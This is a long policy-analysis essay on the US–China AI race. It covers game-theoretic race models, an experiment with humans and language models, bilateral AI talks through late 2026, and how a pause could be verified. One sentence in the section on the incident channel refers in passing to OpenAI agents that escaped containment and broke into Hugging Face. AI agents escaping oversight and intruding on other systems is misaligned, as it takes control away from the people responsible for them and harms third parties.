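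Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits at a rate of 0.3 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.1. Safety knowledge improves at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the companies discount future profits at 0.4 a year, and the disaster rate above the safe level is a constant λ. If two level companies race, their profits grow by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a year, and their future profits are worth 1/(0.4 − 0.2 + λ) times their current yearly profit. If they both pace, their profits grow half as fast but no disaster can happen, so their future profits are worth 1/(0.4 − 0.1), or 3.33 times their current yearly profit. Pacing is therefore at least as profitable as racing once λ reaches 0.1, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster a year.

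But each company chooses on its own, and its choice depends on two cutoffs. For constant risk, these are (1 − g)(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 and (1 − g) × 0.3 = 0.15. If the disaster rate is below 0.1, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not, because either company can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing alone. Between 0.1 and 0.15, both are stable. Above 0.15, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

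The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of joint payoffs, but the upper one is higher. A leader that slows to the safe speed gives up 0.15 a year of growth from its own progress. If its rival slows too, the leader gets back 0.05, because the rival's progress hurts it less. A disaster rate of 0.12 therefore justifies slowing down if the rival does too, but not slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows until the follower has caught up, and the follower then keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

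Between the two cutoffs, the follower's distance matters a good deal. The leader gets its reward for slowing down, a rival that also slows, only when the follower has caught up. If the follower is far behind, the leader has to put up with a long period of losing ground first. The paper's formulas give the largest gap at which a leader at the safe level would still slow down, in months of full-speed progress:

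| Disaster rate a year | Largest gap at which the leader slows | Longest secrecy at which level rivals keep pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 0.12 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.13 | 17 months | 35 months |
| 0.15 or more | Any | Any |

A closer rival can make the leader more willing to slow down, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a tie is the worst case. The follower also has a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if it slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait for it.

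The last column of the table concerns hidden capabilities. Two equally advanced companies can keep each other to the safe speed by threatening to race forever if either exceeds it. But if a company can develop a model for months before its rival sees it, it can build a lasting lead before the rival responds. The companies then keep to the safe speed only if the period of secrecy is short enough, and at a disaster rate just above 0.1, almost any period is too long. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public had anything comparable, and a military project could stay hidden for much longer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy.

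Pacing also requires that safety knowledge not be too far behind. At a disaster rate of 0.12, two evenly matched companies already above the safe level will stop only if safety knowledge can catch up in less than four months. At a rate of 0.2, they will wait up to 14 months. If making today's systems safe would take many years, companies would therefore show less restraint than the cutoffs suggest, at least if they care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everybody else.

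The model is about companies, and only a footnote mentions that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments probably mind a rival's progress more than companies do. If the loss from the rival's progress were 0.25 instead of 0.1, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.025 and the upper one would stay at 0.15. Hostile governments would then gain from a joint slowdown at a much lower risk, but they could also fail to agree on one over a much wider range of risks. The model leaves out sabotage and war, which a government falling behind might prefer to either kind of development.

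### When the follower will not stop

In May, Roussel and colleagues published a model in which two states either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the race has a winner. They built it to test the common objection that a moratorium on superintelligence is against every state's interest. They found that whether the objection holds depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains and how much luck affects the result.

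The lead has no natural unit in this model, but racing instead of pausing is worth 0.15 on the same scale. If skipping safety work saved a country six months, a lead of 0.1 would be four months, 0.2 would be eight and 0.4 would be sixteen. Suppose the loser gets nothing, a catastrophe costs each state twice what a safe victory is worth, and luck plays a fairly small part (0.1 on the paper's scale of uncertainty). Their formulas then give these outcomes:

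| Lead | Stable outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, follower races | 6% |
| 0.4 | Leader pauses, follower races | 1% |

In a tie, a state that broke a joint pause would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the added risk of catastrophe would outweigh the gain, so a pause can last. With a lead of 0.1, the follower would win only 27% of the time in a joint pause but 62% if it raced alone. It therefore races, and so does the leader, whose chance of winning would fall to 38% if it paused. With a lead of 0.2 or more, the leader is safe enough to pause whatever the follower does, and the remaining danger is that the follower races despite the risk and wins. Roussel and colleagues call this last case "Subversion".

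In this case a small lead is worse than a tie or a long lead. Stafford and colleagues likewise found that risk can rise before it falls as the gap widens, though in their model a follower who gambles can also make the leader hurry. The pattern depends on how much the states fear a catastrophe. If they think a catastrophe would be only as bad as a safe victory would be good, they also race when tied, and only a long lead reduces the danger, as in the original 2013 model.

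A mutual pause is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger part in the race and when the prize for winning is smaller. For two equal states, a pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 0.8, as does letting the loser keep 30% of the value of winning. Officials who doubt that superintelligence is possible have less reason to race to build it, so scepticism in Beijing or Washington may also make a pause easier to sustain.

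The paper's argument that a moratorium is becoming more likely is weaker than its mathematics. It relies on signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, including open letters, American polls in which 61% of respondents saw AI as a risk to humanity, and Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The follower's fear decides whether it will join a pause, but the paper has little on what Chinese leaders believe, other than that China was among the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

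### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

A third kind of model concerns why companies hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three equal laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. In the main example, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

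Each laboratory goes faster than the three would choose together, for two reasons. Arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. It also counts the loss of its own business in a catastrophe but not the loss of its rivals' businesses, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

The model measures a laboratory's haste by how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before the laboratory will accept it. If the laboratories decided together, they would accept a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A laboratory that ignores its rivals' losses requires three times as much, 0.75 points. The contest adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. The laboratories therefore turn down many delays that would leave all of them better off.

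| What affects the laboratories' choice | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (one rule for all) | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of two causes is removed first, the contest or the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they cause. Ending the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. If the laboratories already count all the danger, ending the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the possible reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither share is the true one, because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the damage will take three times as much risk for the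 same prize. The order matters less when the effect is measured in months. The contest accounts for 37 or 32 of the 51 months that a common rule would add to the period, depending on the order.

All these numbers come from an example in which Gan set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their compute on research and finish in 18 months. The model therefore explains an assumed speed and is not evidence of how fast real companies race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality would make laboratories exceed the assumed speed even without a contest.

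The number of competitors in Gan's model is more directly relevant to China. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, which race less hard than three, and 81% with four or five. Gan has American laboratories in mind, but a Chinese one competing on the same terms would add only six points of risk to a race among three American ones. By the same formulas, a single developer would behave like laboratories under a common rule, with a 6% risk, and adding one rival would raise that to 53%. A close Chinese rival would therefore add the most risk if the United States had merged its laboratories into one.

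The single developer is so careful partly because it has little reason to hurry in the model. It earns nothing from customers along the way and discounts the future by only 3% a year. A real monopolist with data centres to pay for would presumably be less patient.

If one of the three laboratories nearly stops its research, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026 requires controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If the accord led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would still be 54%. Adding a common speed rule to the same safety work would reduce the risk to 4%.

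### A pause that gets harder to police

A common rule for American laboratories would still not cover China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. This supports the suspicion that Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did. It also means that a pause would take away less of the leader's advantage than Amodei's rule implies, since his rule assumes that the follower keeps advancing at the same speed.

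A pause becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries' compute keeps growing, so a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier faster the later it started. In the other paper, Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed for a given model therefore doubles every year. At that rate, a secret project that would take 12 months at the start of a pause would take 7 months if it began a year later, and 4 if it began after two years. An inspection system that needs six months to detect cheating and organise a response would be fast enough at first but too slow after two years.

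In one of the paper's examples, the countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than one of them gains from the agreement. The exact month depends on the example, but the reasoning suggests that countries should either agree on a pause of limited length or also restrict the growth of compute. The SALT negotiators had an easier task, because the time needed to build a missile did not fall nearly as fast each year as the time needed to build an AI system does.

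### People and language models in the same race

There is less evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and told them to imagine running rival technology companies. The 340 who finished, who were not a student sample, were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African.

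In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they split it.

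The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen it every time. Even in the riskiest group, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it in a setback. Players therefore had good reason to choose Unsafe at least occasionally.

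Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group and that people's general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group later, so the eight-point difference is between groups recruited at different times.

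The effect in the title came from a search for other patterns. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 56% chance into 63%. The risk level had about as large an effect. But a player has to choose Unsafe two more times than the opponent to gain a full step, and the result barely passes the usual test of statistical significance in one version of the analysis and fails it in another. When both players had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with the player who was ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

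The opponent's last move mattered more. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those whose opponent had chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose Unsafe next, by enough to raise a 56% chance to 70%. This is better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. It also fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company's restraint depends on the other's.

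In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Fernández Domingos and Han, tested language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%. Most of the models each kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while the humans varied widely.

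The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it that it was a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so leaders are often those who have already taken more risks. The higher rate among leaders may therefore not mean that leading makes the model take more risks. The same problem complicates the human results, since winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers.

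Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling other models to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised their rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Such results are of little use for predicting what governments will do, because a change of prompt can affect the models' choices more than anything in the race itself.

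### From companies and players to governments

Much of the disagreement about close rivals in these models comes from whether the race has a finish line. In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Gan, the first to arrive gets a reward, so a developer with a close rival can gain a lot from a little extra speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a close rival can be a partner in slowing down. Anthropic's objection to the word "race" implies a world more like Fudenberg and Koh's. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage should give more weight to the models with a finish line, and will be less reassured by the idea of waiting for China to catch up.

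The models also differ in how much harm a hurrying follower does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can go at full speed without adding any danger, because only the most advanced system can cause a disaster and safety knowledge protects both companies equally. A real follower may not use the leader's safety methods, or even know about them, so a Chinese laboratory could have a disaster at a level that an American one had handled safely. Sharing safety research with the follower would make the assumption of equal protection more realistic and help most when the leader was slowing down to wait.

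In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the leader is far ahead, only the follower takes risks, but it is unlikely to win. This is reassuring only if a follower that loses the race cannot cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state might keep building its own superintelligence after losing, a possibility their model excludes.

Only the experiment had people make the choices, and its players differed from governments in ways that could push the result in either direction. They were anonymous strangers who could not talk, make a treaty or inspect each other, which probably made restraint harder. They played for a few pounds, so they had little to fear. Most important, a setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment does not test whether people hold back for fear of a shared catastrophe. That fear is the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in Roussel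 and colleagues' model and in Gan's model of competing laboratories.

The companies in the basic models represent American AI development better than they represent a government. A president can order companies to stop but has to win elections, and Roussel and colleagues accept that electoral pressure could lead to decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Governments also know less than the players or the companies in the models. After every round, the players saw the opponent's choice, accumulated risk and exact position. American officials have to judge China's position from estimates of the gap that range from six weeks to eight months, and they may learn about a secret project only after it has succeeded. If governments copy each other's risk-taking as the players did, a misjudgment could lead them to take risks that the other side never took.

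## Who gets a seat at the table, and what it changes, 2023–2026

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could not talk to each other or inspect each other's work, but governments can try to do both. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024 and did not resume them until September 2026. People who disagree about how close China should be to the frontier also disagree about how its distance from the frontier affects such talks.

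### What each country has to offer

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, and Anthropic argue that a longer American lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to reach a deal. If China were far behind, it would have more reason to want American chips, or a share in whatever American AI produced, and might accept safety rules in exchange. American negotiators could also spend a year on the details without worrying that China would overtake the United States.

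The opposite argument is that having China close behind the United States makes an agreement both necessary and possible, because China then has something to offer. If China could not build a dangerous system for three years anyway, its promise not to build one would be worth little, and the United States would have no reason to limit its own companies in return. A China that was far behind would also have little reason to sign, because an agreement that froze both countries' positions would keep it in second place. The Soviet Union behaved this way when it refused a missile freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, though the balance of missiles was not the only thing that had changed by then.

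### A bargain at two distances

A small example shows where the two arguments conflict. Suppose each country values coming first in a safe world at 100, coming second at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If talks fail, both countries race, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. The United States wins 90% of the races that end safely if its lead is wide, and 60% if its lead is narrow.

If talks fail, the United States can therefore expect 0.75 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 69 with a wide gap, and China 21. With a narrow gap, they can expect 51 and 39, respectively. Each country signs only if the agreement is worth more to it than what it can expect if talks fail.

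| Agreement | Value to the US and China | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze with the US ahead | 100 and 20 | China refuses | China refuses |
| Equal limits | 60 and 60 | US refuses | Both sign |
| US stays ahead and compensates China | 80 and 40 | Both sign | Both sign |

If the first two agreements are the only ones proposed, the countries can agree only when the gap is narrow, which is the parity argument. China rejects the freeze whether the gap is narrow or wide, because even a small chance of coming first is worth something to it. When the gap is wide, though, it only slightly prefers rejecting the freeze to accepting it.

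The third agreement works whether the American lead is large or small. Any deal that removes the danger adds 30 points to the two countries' total regardless of the lead, but the lead affects how they divide those points. The United States could hold out for almost 99 of the 120 points when it is far ahead, but only 81 when China is close. So the leverage argument is about the terms of a deal, while the parity argument applies when the countries cannot divide the gains freely.

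Often they can't. A decisive military advantage is hard to share, and the compensation in the third agreement is a promise that the United States would have to keep after it had won. If a broken promise would leave China with nothing, China should sign with a wide gap only if it is more than 53% sure that the United States will keep its promise, and with a narrow gap only if it is 98% sure. But with a wide gap, China would have less power to hold the United States to that promise.

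China can also wait. If its leaders expect to be close behind in a year, they will compare any offer with 39 instead of 21, even while they are still far behind. A lead therefore gives leverage only if the follower expects it to last. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. He may be right, but a government that limits its imports of American chips will not concede much in a treaty for a promise of more, even if Chinese AI companies might want them badly.

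The example also assumes the risk is 25% whether China is close or far behind. An agreement would add only 6 points if a long lead let the United States take enough care to cut the risk to 5%, but 60 points if a close race raised the risk to 50%. So a close China may make an agreement more necessary mainly by making the alternative more dangerous, and that is not a good reason to want China close.

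### A seat without parity

China first got a seat at the table in November 2023, when it was still well behind the United States in AI. Britain invited it to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where it signed a nonbinding declaration of general principles on catastrophic risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that excluded China reached a more practical agreement that states should help test new models before release.

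Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides wanted to continue, but they did not meet again while Biden was president. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

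*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes the results of this period as modest. It identifies the most significant advance as a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement covers only the decision to fire, so it doesn't rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack, sort the evidence and advise commanders. Those systems could also cause an accidental war. Xiao's centre, CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept.

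Parity in AI had little to do with this agreement. The United States wanted such a promise from China because China has nuclear weapons, and would have wanted it even if Chinese models had been five years behind. The promise was also easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war. So a country that isn't near the AI frontier can still influence how others use AI if it has something else they fear. It is less clear that nuclear weapons would give China a say over how fast American companies train their models.

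### China sets its own table

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and his government published an action plan for governing AI worldwide. The Trump administration had published its own plan, on winning the race, three days earlier. The Chinese plan offered poorer countries help with computing, skills and open models. It supported safety testing but proposed no limit on how capable models could be.

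China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators linked these partnerships to the coming talks with the United States. They made the parity argument from the Chinese point of view, saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

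The dates only partly support this. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, two months before the partnerships and before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The strongest Chinese model that American government testers had examined by then was about eight months behind. China's progress since DeepSeek's R1 may still have contributed to the agreement. But American AI had also become more alarming that spring, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws. A government worried about such models would want to talk to any country that might soon have one or might mistake an American accident for an attack.

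Neither government presented the May agreement as a concession. In a statement on gov.cn, the Chinese foreign ministry called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to develop and govern the technology together. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes that the White House had been accusing Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

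The leaders also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In arms control, strategic stability means that neither country could gain by striking first. If Chinese officials understand the phrase that way, an American attempt to dominate AI would conflict with it. The phrase could also mean only that the two governments want fewer surprises, since they used it to introduce trade deals.

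### One dialogue with two names

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place within trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held them during the eighth round of economic consultations, in the United States, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Negotiating AI alongside tariffs and coal makes it easier to trade concessions across issues, but it leaves AI to economic officials who have many other things to settle.

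After the visit, the White House published its account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own through Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
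| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not contain it. The difference could matter in a later agreement because most researchers use "superintelligence" only for machines that nobody has built yet, so a rule about "super intelligence" might seem not to cover today's models.

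Both texts describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and both mention a communication channel for incidents, but neither defines an incident. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

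The 1963 hotline, to which people have compared the channel, carried messages from leaders who already knew there was a crisis, but an AI accident starts in a company. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to notice and then tell Washington, which would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. A warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an American attack. It would also reveal what the agents could do and how badly OpenAI had contained them, so OpenAI and Washington would both have some reason to keep quiet.

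The September agreement did not limit AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Asked about the dialogue, China's foreign ministry called for the United Nations to be the main channel, with talks between the two countries alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

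A week before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to talk about. That turned out to be right. China, though a close rival, did not get limits on American development, and it probably did not need to be close to get what it did. The United States agreed to the 1963 hotline with the Soviet Union when it was well ahead in missiles, because a misunderstanding with a weaker nuclear power can still be fatal.

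Trump's view of the danger may explain the lack of limits better than the size of the gap does. In the bargaining example, a United States with a narrow lead accepts equal limits only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 12%. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. If Trump puts the risk at 2%, he should refuse equal limits unless China is almost level. Xi's caution may be sincere, but he also gives up little by urging it, because slower progress at the frontier would help China as the country that is behind.

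### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. After returning to Washington, Bessent instead told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

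If both governments mean it, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said it meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target on a battlefield would break the first rule but probably not the second. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves 500 targets in an eight-hour shift is involved in every strike but spends less than a minute on each.

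The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for better coordination against the security risks of AI, so that the technology "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is not a promise about weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

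It is also unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account reports an exchange of testing methods. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next session as due that month. It proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The United States was trying to lengthen its lead at the same time. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the strains on the relationship, but Xi still met Trump and asked for more cooperation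 on AI.

So pressing the American advantage does not seem to make talks impossible. Whether the advantage can be traded for safety is still unclear, and the Trump administration has hardly tried. It allowed sales of the H200 without publicly asking for any limit on Chinese AI in return, then tightened other restrictions without publicly offering to lift them in exchange for such a limit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

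### An accord that needs no Chinese signature

Six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, days after Xi's visit. They voluntarily promised safety controls and audits, but the accord does not limit the speed of development.

The argument for such an accord is that it can start immediately and covers the companies that build the most capable systems. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the next official ones, while OpenAI had agreements with four outside evaluation groups seven weeks after the accord. If the next dangerous model comes from an American laboratory, an audit there is more useful than a promise from Beijing. Audits also hardly affect the American lead, so the United States gives up nothing it could have traded in a negotiation.

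The accord might also make an international agreement easier. A government cannot make credible promises to another government about its own companies unless it can tell what they are doing. Auditors who learn to examine American laboratories will also know more about examining Chinese ones. Amodei's three steps follow roughly this order, beginning with evaluators inside companies and ending with Beijing.

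But a voluntary promise is weakest when a company has the most reason to break it. OpenAI has already given evaluators less access than Sam Altman pledged in September, even without a serious breakdown between the company and its auditors. The accord also leaves out the Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights. In Gan's three-laboratory model, more safety work without a common speed limit makes the laboratories race harder, which cancels part of the benefit.

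The accord is no substitute for talks with China, because American audits cannot prevent a Chinese accident or a war that starts from a misunderstanding. A president who dislikes international rules could still cite the accord as proof that he has done enough.

### What inspectors would have to see

Verification means ways for each party to check that the other is keeping an agreement. How hard it is depends on the promise.

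| Promise | What the other country has to find out | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about incidents | Whether a government knew of one and kept quiet | An agreed channel, with no public definition of an incident |
| Keep humans in charge of weapons | How secret military systems work | Leaders' statements, without inspections |
| Test models before release | Which tests a company ran, and on which version | Outside evaluators in some American companies |
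| Limit computing power | How many chips there are, where they are, and what they are doing | Satellite images of large sites, and trade records |
| Limit the speed of AI research | How much research AI does, and how fast secret models improve | Mostly companies' own reports |

Counting chips is the most developed idea. Grok 3, a model from early 2025, took about 3.6 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. If one advanced chip of that period performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 100,000 of them would need three and a half months to train it. They would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide from satellites or power grid operators.

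DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 and took about a ninetieth of the computing power to train. A thousand of the same chips could have trained it in four months, using about 1.4 megawatts, in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors who looked only for huge data centres would have found Grok 3 but missed R1. The most capable models of late 2026 take much more computing power than R1 did, so a secret project of that size would not reach today's frontier. But training methods keep improving, so a limit on computing power has to fall over time to keep catching models of the same capability.

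Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to work out what it was doing, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or test a model for safety. They would also have to do this without learning the company's secrets. In one method, the chips would save occasional snapshots of any model in training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it and compare the results with the snapshots. This works only if the owner cannot alter what the chips save, and neither government has agreed to install such chips.

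Inspectors would also have to work faster as a pause went on, because in Gan's model a secret project takes less time the later it starts.

Inspection would also require the two countries to reveal different things. Anyone can already test the leading Chinese models after release, because their developers publish the weights, and American and British testers have tested Kimi K3. The Chinese government cannot examine the weights of the leading American models, so it has more to learn from inspections of released models, and the United States has more to hide. The reverse is true of chips, because China would have to declare where its chips are, including smuggled ones, and would expose the smuggling routes. Stalin faced a similar problem with the Baruch Plan.

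A complete register of data centres would help build trust, but it would also give each country a list of targets if, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, governments might bomb or hack a data centre to stop a rival's project. Cold War negotiators could accept this risk because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept submarines that no inspector could find, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

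*Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to help develop tools for a slowdown, which suggests that its signatories thought the existing ones were inadequate. Promises that need little checking, such as warning each other of accidents, can come first. A speed limit on AI research would matter most for preventing loss of control, but the tools for checking it are the least ready.

### Everybody else

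In a strictly multipolar world, other countries would have their own frontier models and could offer to hold back in developing them. None is close to that yet, but several have other kinds of leverage, and the United States and China have been competing to win them over.

In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026)). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). China has its own group of 28 partners. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman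 said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

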